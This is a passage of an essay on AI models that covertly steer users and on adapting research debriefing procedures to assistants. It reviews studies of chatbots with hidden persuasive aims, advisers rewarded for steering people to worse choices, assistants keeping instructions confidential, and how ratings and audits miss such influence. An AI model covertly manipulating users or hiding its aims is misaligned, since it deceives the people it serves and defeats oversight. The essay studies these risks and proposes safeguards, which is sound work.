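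Disclosure itself also affects people. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with an AI companion called Day, then told them in an interview what Day had been trying to do in each conversation. Some felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues recommend explaining a chatbot's aims to users on request, so that people can enjoy the conversation and still be able to find out what the chatbot was doing. That may suit everyday use, but it won't work for a hindsight test, because people who suspect nothing have no reason to ask. Only 22 percent of the people who talked to Salvi and colleagues' openly pushy chatbot noticed any bias.

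After the disclosure, users should get to make the decision again. Research has no real equivalent, but someone who has chosen a book or drafted a letter with an assistant's help can often still change it. This is the only step where the procedure can do more for users than it does for research participants. Whether users keep or drop the choice is also better evidence of how they view the influence than their saying "I don't mind."

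A real second chance has to come before the choice is final, and people have to lose nothing by taking it. It should also include the options the assistant steered them away from, described fairly. A shopper who can only keep a book or return it can't make her original decision again, because that decision included other options.

### Deleting the conversation and recording the objection

Deleting a conversation is the closest equivalent to withdrawing data from a study, but deletion can come too late. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study of chatbots with hidden aims, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) told participants that they could withdraw their data at any point. The researchers also plan to release the data to other researchers, and they won't be able to recall the copies. Developers who train on conversations have a similar problem, because deleting a conversation does not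 remove what a model has already learned from it. Developers should keep conversations out of training until users have received the disclosure and had some time to respond.

A company also loses much less from deletion than a researcher does. A researcher deceives people to get data, so a participant who withdraws their data takes back what the deception was meant to obtain. A bookseller's assistant influences people to get sales, so the company can delete the conversation and still keep the money. A fairer equivalent is for the company to give up the commission too, and to exclude the sale from any figures it uses to judge the assistant's performance.

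The developer should log the objection before it deletes anything, because otherwise there would be no record of the users who objected most strongly. The log needs only the type of influence, the date and the person's reason, if they gave one.

### What people did after a chatbot sold them a book

Salvi and colleagues' experiment includes most of these steps. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books, through a website where people can say in advance whether they are willing to take part in deceptive studies. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, either with an ordinary search page or by talking to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. Participants then chose whether to keep the book or take $1. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, told participants which books had been sponsored, and let them choose again between the book and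 the dollar.

Everyone thought they would get the book. The researchers found out only after collecting the data that they couldn't supply the books, so they paid people the price of their book instead.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book before disclosure | Kept the book after disclosure | Keepers who switched to the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 (8%) |
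| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 (11%) |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 (17%) |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 (15%) |
| Persuading chatbot told to avoid being noticed | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 (16%) |

About 20 percent of people would have picked a sponsored book if they had chosen at random. Compared with that share, the search page made little or no difference, while the persuading chatbot roughly tripled it. After disclosure, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points with the persuading chatbot and by 1.2 points with the search page.

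The five-point drop is larger than it sounds, because only about 35 percent of people had kept their book and so could give it up. Of the 152 who kept theirs after talking to the persuading chatbot, 26, or about one in six, gave it up when they learned the truth. Another five people switched from the dollar to the book, so the net loss was 21 people, or one in seven of those who had kept the book.

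Some people change their minds whenever they are asked the same thing twice, and the search group helps to allow for this. In that group, 8 percent of keepers switched to the dollar. The persuading chatbot's figure is about 10 points higher, though with groups this small the true difference could be from 2 to 17 points.

The proportion may be even higher among people who had been steered. Many of the 152 had chosen a book that wasn't sponsored, so the disclosure gave them less reason to reconsider. If the 152 chose sponsored books as often as the rest of their group, about 93 of them had one. If all 26 people who switched were among those 93, then 28 percent of the people with a sponsored book gave it up.

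The other 252 people in that group had taken the dollar at the start. If they resented the chatbot, they had no way to show it in the second decision.

People in the labelled version had read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and had seen which ones. If they had taken this in, they should have learned little from the later disclosure. Yet they gave up their books about as often as people who had seen no labels, and only 40 percent had reported noticing any bias. A label shown during a conversation is therefore a poor substitute for an explanation afterwards.

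### Did people endorse the choice, or did the chatbot?

People kept the books the chatbot sold them at least as often as books they had found by searching, and most still kept them after the disclosure. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people were convinced they wanted the books. If the chatbot had only pushed them into picking books they didn't want, they argue, people would have taken the dollar.

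The chatbot may also have created the preference that people consulted when they decided whether to keep the book. The experiment's design gives this some support, because the sponsored book was picked at random. If another of the five had been sponsored, the chatbot would have praised that one, many people would have chosen it, and there is no reason to think fewer would have kept it. This is much like having two chatbots argue opposite sides of the road charge and finding that both groups are grateful. So keeping a book can't show that it was the best of the five for the person who kept it.

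Her choice does show that she found the book acceptable. The books came from readers' lists of the best of the past two decades, and the chatbot searched for ones that matched what each person asked for, so someone could be steered towards one, enjoy it and lose almost nothing. But she might think the chatbot behaved badly and still want to read the book, and she can't express that by choosing between a book and a dollar.

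People can also switch when the chatbot had little influence on their choice. The chatbot that described every book neutrally hardly changed what people chose, but after the disclosure, 14 of the 122 people who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and only one person switched the other way. Some of the 14 were probably protesting against a hidden sponsor rather than correcting a bad choice. Their objection is legitimate, but it means that the number of people who switch doesn't measure how many ended up with the wrong book.

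Both explanations fit the finding that most people kept their books. To separate them, researchers could let people choose again from the same five books, using the catalogue's descriptions. They could then compare these choices with those of people who had only ever read those descriptions. If the persuaded group still picked the sponsored book far more often, the chatbot's influence would have lasted past the disclosure. Researchers could also ask a random half of the participants for their book-or-dollar decision only after the disclosure, since some people may have stuck with their first answer just to be consistent.

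Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that most people who kept a book did not think the chatbot's secret was reason enough to give the book up. This does not show that they approved of what the chatbot did.

### Verdicts from people who don't know

Developers learn what users think mostly from ratings, which users usually give without being told how the assistant may have influenced them. An experiment with deliberately bad advisers shows that such ratings can reveal little.

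Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people several imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. People rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. The other two secretly aimed to steer people to a worse option, and one of them was also given a set of manipulation tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an account of the version published in PNAS that September, reports that the instructions offered the adviser 100 points for getting someone to pick the hidden target, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.

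In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a worse option about 42 percent of the time after talking to either misdirecting adviser, compared with 13 percent after talking to the neutral one. The gap was larger in the financial scenarios, at up to 38 percentage points. The manipulation tactics did not reliably increase this effect.

| Called the adviser helpful | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
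|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional decisions | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

For emotional decisions, the neutral adviser and the one with only a hidden aim got practically the same score, so a company that compared them by user satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

In the financial scenarios, 29 percent of participants who talked to the adviser with tactics mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked, and participants also rated that adviser less helpful. Ratings can therefore reveal clumsy manipulation, but they are least useful for manipulation that people don't notice, which is the kind a hindsight test is for. The decisions were also imaginary, so nobody experienced the consequences of a bad one.

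People who use an assistant in real life do have to live with the results. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and the University of Toronto among others, searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that risked leaving people with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that weren't really their own. Users tended to rate such conversations more favourably than average. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that someone had acted on the assistant's judgement or followed its script, but people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave good ratings.

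That exception matters because hindsight is useful only if it brings new information. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message the assistant wrote has learned something from the result, but someone who acts on a false belief may never learn that it was false, because somebody else usually has to tell them.

Ratings also shape the assistant, because developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed delaying the rating. In this method, a model simulates what would happen after the user takes the advice, and the rater sees this before judging the answer. A shopper might learn, for instance, that the television she was told about lacks the feature she wanted. In tests with people, assistants trained this way helped users reach their goals more often and left them more satisfied than assistants trained on immediate ratings.

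This improves on asking people right away, but the rater learns only how the advice turned out, not how the assistant got her to take it. If Salvi and colleagues' shoppers had just read their books, most would probably have been content and never have heard of the sponsor. A simulation is also limited to the consequences the model predicts. Training on hindsight should improve an assistant's advice, but it can't show that people accept the assistant's methods.

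Shen and colleagues came closer by asking for a moral judgement after a disclosure. They had 1,035 people talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In most versions the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or well-meant, such as pointing out cheaper options. Afterwards the researchers revealed the aim and asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it "is morally wrong".

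That question covers the aim of the influence but not its concealment. Suppose a chatbot has been secretly encouraging someone to rest more. She may see nothing wrong with rest and still dislike being steered without her knowledge. Before the reveal, when they had to guess, participants were asked whether the chatbot had good intentions and how manipulative it was. Asking those questions again afterwards, along with whether participants minded, would have shown what the disclosure changed.

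Shen and colleagues also called their study authorized deception, although the consent form said only that the researchers would not describe all the details up front. Like the wording given to the restaurant customers, this prepares people only for information to be left out.

### A worked protocol: steering people towards a second opinion

Suppose a developer trains its assistant to steer people towards a second opinion. When someone describes a decision, the assistant encourages them to talk to another person before acting, and raises it again if they ignore the suggestion. It never discloses this aim. There is a good case for encouraging second opinions, because AI models readily affirm what people tell them. But getting one can take time and money. The behaviour also protects the developer, which is less likely to be blamed for a bad decision if somebody else agreed with it.

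**Description and review.** The developer runs the new version and the old one on 500 typical questions. The new version recommends a second opinion in 70 percent of its answers and the old one in 20 percent. Outside reviewers read 50 randomly chosen answers and find two in which the assistant tells someone to consult a partner they have described as frightening. The developer must fix this before continuing. The reviewers also limit the first test to reversible decisions, such as signing up for a course. Then 300 users read the description and some of the answers, and the test goes ahead only if few of them object.

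**Sample.** The developer invites users at random until it has 3,000 adults who expect to make a decision of this kind within a month. The consent form tells them that the assistant may try to influence their decision without saying so, and that the researchers will explain everything straight after the conversation.

**Comparison groups.** A third of the people talk to the steering version, a third to the old version, and a third to a version that steers them the opposite way, towards trusting their own judgement. This third version serves the same purpose as random sponsorship in the book experiment. The old version is what users would otherwise have, though it isn't perfectly neutral. One of Shen and colleagues' comparison groups suggests that even a chatbot with no hidden aim may shift people's beliefs slightly.

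**Disclosure.** After the conversation, people say what they plan to do. Those who used the steering version then read this message:

> We trained this assistant to get you to ask someone else before deciding. It did so in the three replies highlighted below, without telling you that this was one of its aims. Our company benefits if you take this advice, because you are less likely to blame us if the decision goes badly. You can now change your plan, and you can also delete the conversation. We will pay you in full whatever you choose.

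The message leaves out the reasons for the behaviour. People give one verdict before they hear the reasons and another afterwards, as in the road-charge study. People who used the opposite version get a matching message. People who used the old version read a description of the steering version, with sample replies, and say how they would have felt about using it.

**Questions.** Everyone answers the same five, with the wording adjusted for people who have only read about the steering:

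1. In your own words, what was the assistant trying to get you to do?
2. What do you now plan to do about your decision?
3. Do you mind that the assistant did this?
4. If you had known about it, would you have refused to use this version?
5. Should the assistant carry on as it is, do this only if it says so first, or stop?

The first question checks whether people understood the disclosure, and the last separates people who dislike the advice from people who only dislike the secrecy. A month later, when most people have made their decision, the researchers ask how it turned out and repeat the last three questions.

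The developer gives the reviewers its pass mark and the exact wording of the disclosure before it recruits anyone. Otherwise it could soften the wording until the behaviour passed.

Suppose it requires an objection rate below 5 percent and expects 800 people in each group to understand the disclosure and answer both times. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, it can accept at most 29 people out of 800 (3.6 percent) saying at least once that they would have refused.

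The same limit applies to the group that only read about the steering version. The limit is strict for this group, since surrogates seem to overestimate distress, but using the steering version can't have won them over.

The developer also needs a rule for the 200 or so people in each group who drop out or never understand the disclosure. If they all counted as objectors, no behaviour could pass. As with people who ignore a debriefing message, the researchers could try much harder to reach a random 60 of them. They could then treat the result as unsettled if more than three of the 60 would have refused.

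If, in the opposite version, people are just as happy to have been steered towards their own judgement, their answers show that they tolerate being steered in either direction on decisions like these. The developer could then say that users don't object to the steering, but it couldn't cite their approval as evidence that second opinions are good for them.

Finally, the developer commits to ending the secrecy if more than a quarter of the people who used the steering version want the assistant to disclose the steering beforehand.

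Suppose 22 of the 800 people who used the steering version and 27 of the 800 who only read about it would have refused it. Both figures are within the limit. But 290 of the people who used it, or 36 percent, say the assistant should do this only if it tells people first. The developer can keep the behaviour, but the assistant must first tell people that it encourages second opinions and why.

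## Where the comparison fails for assistants with hundreds of millions of users

In the second-opinion test, 22 of the 800 people who used the steering version (2.75 percent) would have refused it, and the behaviour passed. According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. If it gave all of them an assistant that behaved this way, then at the same rate the assistant would be steering 33 million people who would have refused.

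Psychologists and regulators designed the research procedure for studies with a few hundred volunteers, a clear end, and a review board that earns nothing from the result. Developers can adapt most of its steps, but each adaptation leaves a problem unsolved.

### What a small objection rate means for 1.2 billion people

The last column of this table uses the 3/*n* bound.

| Objection rate | Objectors in a study of 600 | Objectors among 1.2 billion users | People to ask, with none objecting, to rule out a higher rate |
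|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 60 million | 60 |
| 1% | 6 | 12 million | 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 1.2 million | 3,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0006 | 1,200 | 3 million |

A survey can't show that a hidden influence on this scale has only a handful of objectors. That would require three million people to read a blunt description of the influence without a single objection, which no developer will achieve.

The benefits of an influence also grow with the number of users, and a person who objects has the same complaint whether she is one of 24 or one of 33 million. Scale alone therefore doesn't require a developer to accept only a tiny fraction of the objection rate that a research team would. But it makes rare reactions nearly certain to occur. If an influence seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with 3,000 people will almost certainly miss the harm, and the full release will harm about 1,200 people.

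Scale also weakens a developer's excuses for not offering an off switch. Building one costs about the same for 33 million people as for 24, and a developer usually has no study that would be ruined by telling people what the switch turns off.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much hidden influence changes people in everyday use. The researchers built an assistant and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions.

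For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The instructions allowed it to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version. At the end, the researchers gave some of the ordinary version's users a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

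| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side, in standard deviations | 0.034 (range 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, counted as a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |
| Chance that a random persuaded person is further towards the chatbot's side than a random unpersuaded one | 51% | 60% |

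The last row is calculated from the first, on the assumption that answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group. With no persuasion, it would be 50 percent.

These results suggest that covert influence is weak. The researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the steered group still never encountered basic income. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but their views didn't shift any further. Velez and colleagues compare the effect with that of campaign advertisements on people's opinions of candidates, which is also small.

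However, the tenfold gap may exaggerate the difference in lasting influence. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the hidden version's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though these people were not a random group. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

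The experiment also shows why a small influence is hard to judge in hindsight. An average shift of 0.05 points could mean that one person in 20 moved a whole point and the other 19 didn't move. Nobody can tell which person moved, because some people change their minds over eight weeks anyway. A participant who says the assistant had no effect on her may well be right, but neither she nor the researchers can check. Yet one percentage point in an electorate of 100 million is a million votes. The estimate's range includes zero, so it is too uncertain to rely on, but Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

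So users can judge only the method. A developer that has measured the average effect should include it in the disclosure, for example: "On average, this version moved people slightly against basic income. We can't tell whether it moved you."

Nobody seems to have asked the participants to judge even the method. The researchers told participants at consent that they might be exposed to persuasive information. That is more than the Reddit posters were told, but it falls short of authorized deception because it doesn't reveal that the assistant itself might have a hidden aim. Review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt, but Velez and colleagues don't say on what grounds. The exemption for benign behavioural interventions covers only brief ones, so it would not easily apply to eight weeks of persuasion. But the research was privately funded, so the boards may have had more freedom.

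Velez and colleagues describe the payments, surveys and safety monitoring in detail but don't mention a debriefing. They asked people to rate the assistant, apparently without telling them about its instructions. On five-point scales, the steered group agreed slightly more than the control group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it seemed biased (0.12). They were slightly less willing to recommend it (0.13) or to keep using it (0.14), but trusted it just as much. Some of them had evidently half-noticed something. We still don't know how many would have minded if the researchers had shown them the instructions, though it would have been easy to ask.

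### An influence nobody planned

Velez and colleagues at least had instructions they could disclose, but many of an assistant's influences don't come from instructions. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, ran a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. The assistant generally advised people to cut back, and this changed their planned and actual spending. There was no secret aim to reveal, but someone who cancelled a holiday on this advice might want to know that the assistant tells most people to spend less.

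Other unplanned influences are more troubling. Sharma and colleagues found people in Claude conversations who had the assistant write their romantic messages, choose the emojis and specify how many hours to wait before sending, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it and felt the words had not been their own. Conversations with a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality were rare, at 0.076 percent, but at that rate an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

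Developers can't count on users to report covert influence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss morally dubious acts with two chatbots, one of which secretly tried to change their judgements. The judgements shifted and were still different two weeks later, but people rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The study is small, and the persuasive chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled out drift as the explanation. Equal ratings don't prove that nobody noticed the influence, but a developer watching only those ratings would have missed it.

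The best fix is for the developer to disclose what it has measured instead of what it intended. It could keep a random group of consenting users on an older version, compare what the two groups later believe and do, and tell people about any differences. It should also look for attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for this because an attempt that seems to fail in testing can still create doubt or influence vulnerable people whom the test left out.

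But if both versions urge thrift, comparing them won't show the effect of that advice. The developer would need a group that doesn't use its assistant at all, and those people may use a competitor's. The developer will also find only the effects it thinks to measure, so it can't debrief users about any others, and there may be many. Linch (2026) judges in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

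### No end to the session

Researchers can debrief people when a study ends, but an assistant's user may keep using it indefinitely, asking about a recipe one day and a pension the next. People in Velez and colleagues' steered group averaged about 65 conversations each, and only about two mentioned basic income. By the end of eight weeks, few of them could have remembered what the assistant said.

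An influence can also outlast the behaviour that caused it. In a nine-day pilot, Velez and colleagues instructed the assistant to tell some participants that social media is good for mental health and give others a balanced account. While the instructions were in place, the first group's views were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than the second group's. Three weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the gap was still 0.10, and it took about nine weeks to shrink to 0.03, which could be chance. So a developer that finds a bad influence and quietly removes it still has more to do, because users may still be affected.

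The day a developer changes or removes a behaviour is the closest equivalent to the end of a study, and a good time to debrief the people it affected. If the behaviour continues, the developer could create endings by debriefing people before decisions that are hard to reverse, and by debriefing a random sample of users every month. It should also switch the behaviour off for the people it debriefs until they have given their verdict. Otherwise they return to an assistant that is still influencing them, and the debriefing is only a warning. Warnings did not protect people in the experiments with biased writing suggestions.

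If a company with 1.2 billion users debriefed one in 1,000 each month, it could hear from up to 1.2 million people, far more than it needs to estimate what share of users object. But the other 99.9 percent would get no explanation that month, whereas debriefing in a study tells participants the truth as well as collecting their verdicts. Messaging everyone about every influence would not solve this, since people soon stop reading such messages.

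### The company as its own review board

An IRB member with a conflicting interest is kept out of the review. The company that makes an assistant, however, decides what to test, what counts as a pass and whether to publish, and it has a financial interest in the result. OpenAI reports that its advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. Advertisements need not affect an assistant's answers, but they give the company a reason to want users to feel inclined to buy.

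Companies can be frank about their own products. Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, reported that worrying patterns had apparently become more common in user feedback over the previous year. They also published the prompts they used to classify conversations, but outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. The classifier was also one of Anthropic's own models. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a classifier could meet that standard while confusing "moderate" with "severe" quite often.

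Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits. Hidden persuasion has to appear in an assistant's replies, so outsiders could check for it without the company's permission by regularly asking the assistant the same questions and watching for changes. Their results show this is feasible. The steered version mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, so auditors who held 88 similar conversations would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mention.

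Recognising the influence would be harder, because a single remark about basic income looks innocent and auditors wouldn't know which subjects to watch. Velez and colleagues' assistant also argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, depending on their views. Auditors who combined its replies to many users could have found little overall bias, and auditors with new accounts might not have triggered the instructions. They would need accounts with realistic histories and preferably the assistant's full instructions, which only the company can supply.

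Auditors also can't find out whether users mind, because only the company can contact those users. The company could let an outside body choose the sample, write the questions and publish the answers, but it could withdraw permission after a bad result unless a law or contract prevented it.

Velez and colleagues think commercial pressure may help, since a company that steers people risks driving them away. Their evidence is fairly weak. The steered group said they were less inclined to keep using the assistant, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else. Because they were being paid to use it, their message counts don't show whether real customers would have stayed or left.

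### Assistants that explain themselves

Having the assistant deliver its own debriefing would be convenient because it has the transcript, can answer questions, and is already talking to the user. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot corrected false beliefs that another chatbot had just created.

An assistant is a poor judge of its own influence and may have instructions to hide it. Velez and colleagues checked that their default model would keep its instructions confidential when asked. Milgram's experimenter knew that the shocks were fake, but an assistant may not reliably know what habits it acquired in training, so it could sincerely deny steering anyone and be wrong.

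A good persuader can also talk people into approving of what it did. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world championship debaters, some with £1,000 bonuses at stake. The AI was reliably more persuasive. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. If such a system tells a user why its hidden aim was good for her, her approval may reflect little more than its skill at persuasion. This is another case of self-produced approval, in which the influence produces the approval during the debriefing itself.

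The developer should debrief users with a fixed text that outside reviewers have approved, show it outside the conversation, and quote the assistant's words beside it. A model from another company could answer users' questions. To test whether the assistant can explain its influence fairly, the developer could give half of the users the fixed text and let the assistant explain itself to the other half. If the second group understands the influence no better but approves of it more, the assistant has been defending its influence.

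A fixed debriefing text can't cover a billion different conversations, so a model will have to choose which passages to quote from each one, and it may miss tendencies it shares with the assistant. The developer also can't stop people from going back to the assistant and asking, "Should I be worried about this?", and many users will remember that answer rather than the developer's debriefing.

### What users agreed to

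The participants in the eight-week experiment had at least agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasion. Someone who opens an account with an assistant accepts terms of service, much as Facebook's users accepted its data use policy. These terms cover every feature, including ones the company hasn't built yet, so a user can't accept help with her tax return while declining attempts to change her politics.

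The company can ask for specific agreement instead. Before testing a hidden influence, it could invite people as the second-opinion protocol does, and let those who decline keep the same service. For an influence it wants to keep permanently, it could offer a setting that names the subject and is off by default.

Asking people to agree to a specific test is fairer to them but makes the results less informative about everyone else. Velez and colleagues enrolled fewer than one in 1,000 of the voters they invited. Of those they randomised, 52 percent were Democrats and 83 percent had voted in 2024, compared with 39 and 72 percent of all registered voters in the three states. If 1.2 billion users responded at the same rate, the company would have about a million volunteers, who could be just as unusual. People who hate the idea of an assistant influencing them are probably the least likely to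 accept, so the objection rate among volunteers will tend to be too low. The company can partly correct for this by asking a sample of those who decline why they did so.

A deeper difference is that people can refuse to take part in a psychology experiment, but users can't refuse all of an assistant's influence while still using it. If they turn down one version, they get another, which also has to mention some things first and leave others out. They can choose between influences that the company describes to them, or they can stop using the assistant, which becomes harder as schools and employers come to expect people to use it.

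### People who never used the assistant

Milgram's experiment mainly affected its participants, although they could also upset their families afterwards. When an assistant writes a message for a user to send, someone else receives it. The romantic scripts in Sharma and colleagues' study included advice on physical escalation and "psychological manipulation tactics". The user might be delighted with them in hindsight, but the other person had no transcript, no debriefing and no account to delete. In other conversations, Claude relied on one side's account to tell users that someone they knew was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and to recommend what to do about the relationship.

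Other effects spread through markets and votes. If an assistant persuaded many millions of households to spend less, shops would lose sales and might cut jobs, whether or not their staff had ever used it. Gorodnichenko and Heil didn't test this, but what households spend becomes income for other people. Someone whose side narrowly lost a referendum would have reason to complain about hidden persuasion even if every persuaded voter was glad of it.

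Influence doesn't always spread to other people. Costello and colleagues had people write mock social media posts after talking to their chatbots. The posts improved greatly when the chatbot had argued against a conspiracy theory, but changed little when it had argued for one. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe.

A developer can include some outsiders in the procedure. It could show people the kind of messages an assistant writes and ask whether they would object to receiving one. For effects on a community, it could ask the community's representatives, as the University of Zurich's checklist now suggests. It could also release a new behaviour in some towns before others and compare whole towns, including people who don't use the assistant. A trial that assigns individual users to groups can miss these effects, because people in both groups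 live in the same economy and talk to each other.

People affected by an assistant they don't use lack the protections that research participants get. Most will never know that the assistant affected them, and nobody has a list of them. They also can't withdraw from an election result or a recession. If a developer reports that 97 percent of users approved, that figure leaves out all of these people, who may have the strongest complaint when the influence is political or economic.

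### Does the comparison ask too much?

One objection to the comparison is that it is unfair to hold assistants, which are useful products, to the rules for psychology experiments. Teachers change what children believe, newspapers choose which stories to put on the front page, and search engines rank answers. None of them debrief the people they influence, and most people would find it absurd if they did.

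In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. On this distinction, an assistant that just gives someone good reasons has nothing left to disclose, because the person has already had the chance to judge them. Simon also expects AI to have less influence than the experiments suggest, because it is hard to get people's attention.

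Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI influence in the 2026 US midterm elections and didn't find it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending, yet Democrats outperformed the polls by about four points in key races. When one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, 1.7 percent replied. This is good evidence against large effects from campaign messages. It is less relevant to assistants, which people consult by choice, and polls that were off by four points couldn't reveal a one-point shift.

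The objection is right about ordinary, open advice. Someone who asks for the case against a road charge and gets it needs no debriefing. A company that sent her one anyway would waste her time and teach her to ignore the messages that matter.

It is weaker where the assistant has an aim it doesn't reveal. People could inspect the reasons Velez and colleagues' assistant gave them, but couldn't see that it had chosen those reasons because they opposed the user's own view. In the pilot, the assistant had instructions not to volunteer any harms of social media. A user who can reject a bad argument still can't weigh evidence deliberately kept from her. Simon's distinction is sound, and by his standard these influences are closer to manipulation than they first appear.

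Teachers and newspapers also face checks that partly serve as a debriefing. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, so rivals and readers can criticise it, and parents can look at a textbook. A conversation with an assistant is private and different for each user, so nobody else sees what the assistant left out. An assistant is also faster than a human persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of the AI's advantage to its ability to produce a lot of information quickly, and coached experts could match it only when it had to write at human speed and length.

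Search engines are a harder case, because their results can also be personalized and few users know how the company ranks them. But perhaps people have just held search engines to too low a standard, as they did with Facebook's ordinary feed.

A sensible developer would use the full procedure only for influences that it hides or profits from, and for those that measurably change decisions people can't easily reverse. For everything else, it could publish what it has measured and debrief a sample of users. The second-opinion assistant would need the full procedure only until it disclosed its aim. After that, it would be much more like a teacher, and the developer could mostly leave users to argue with it.
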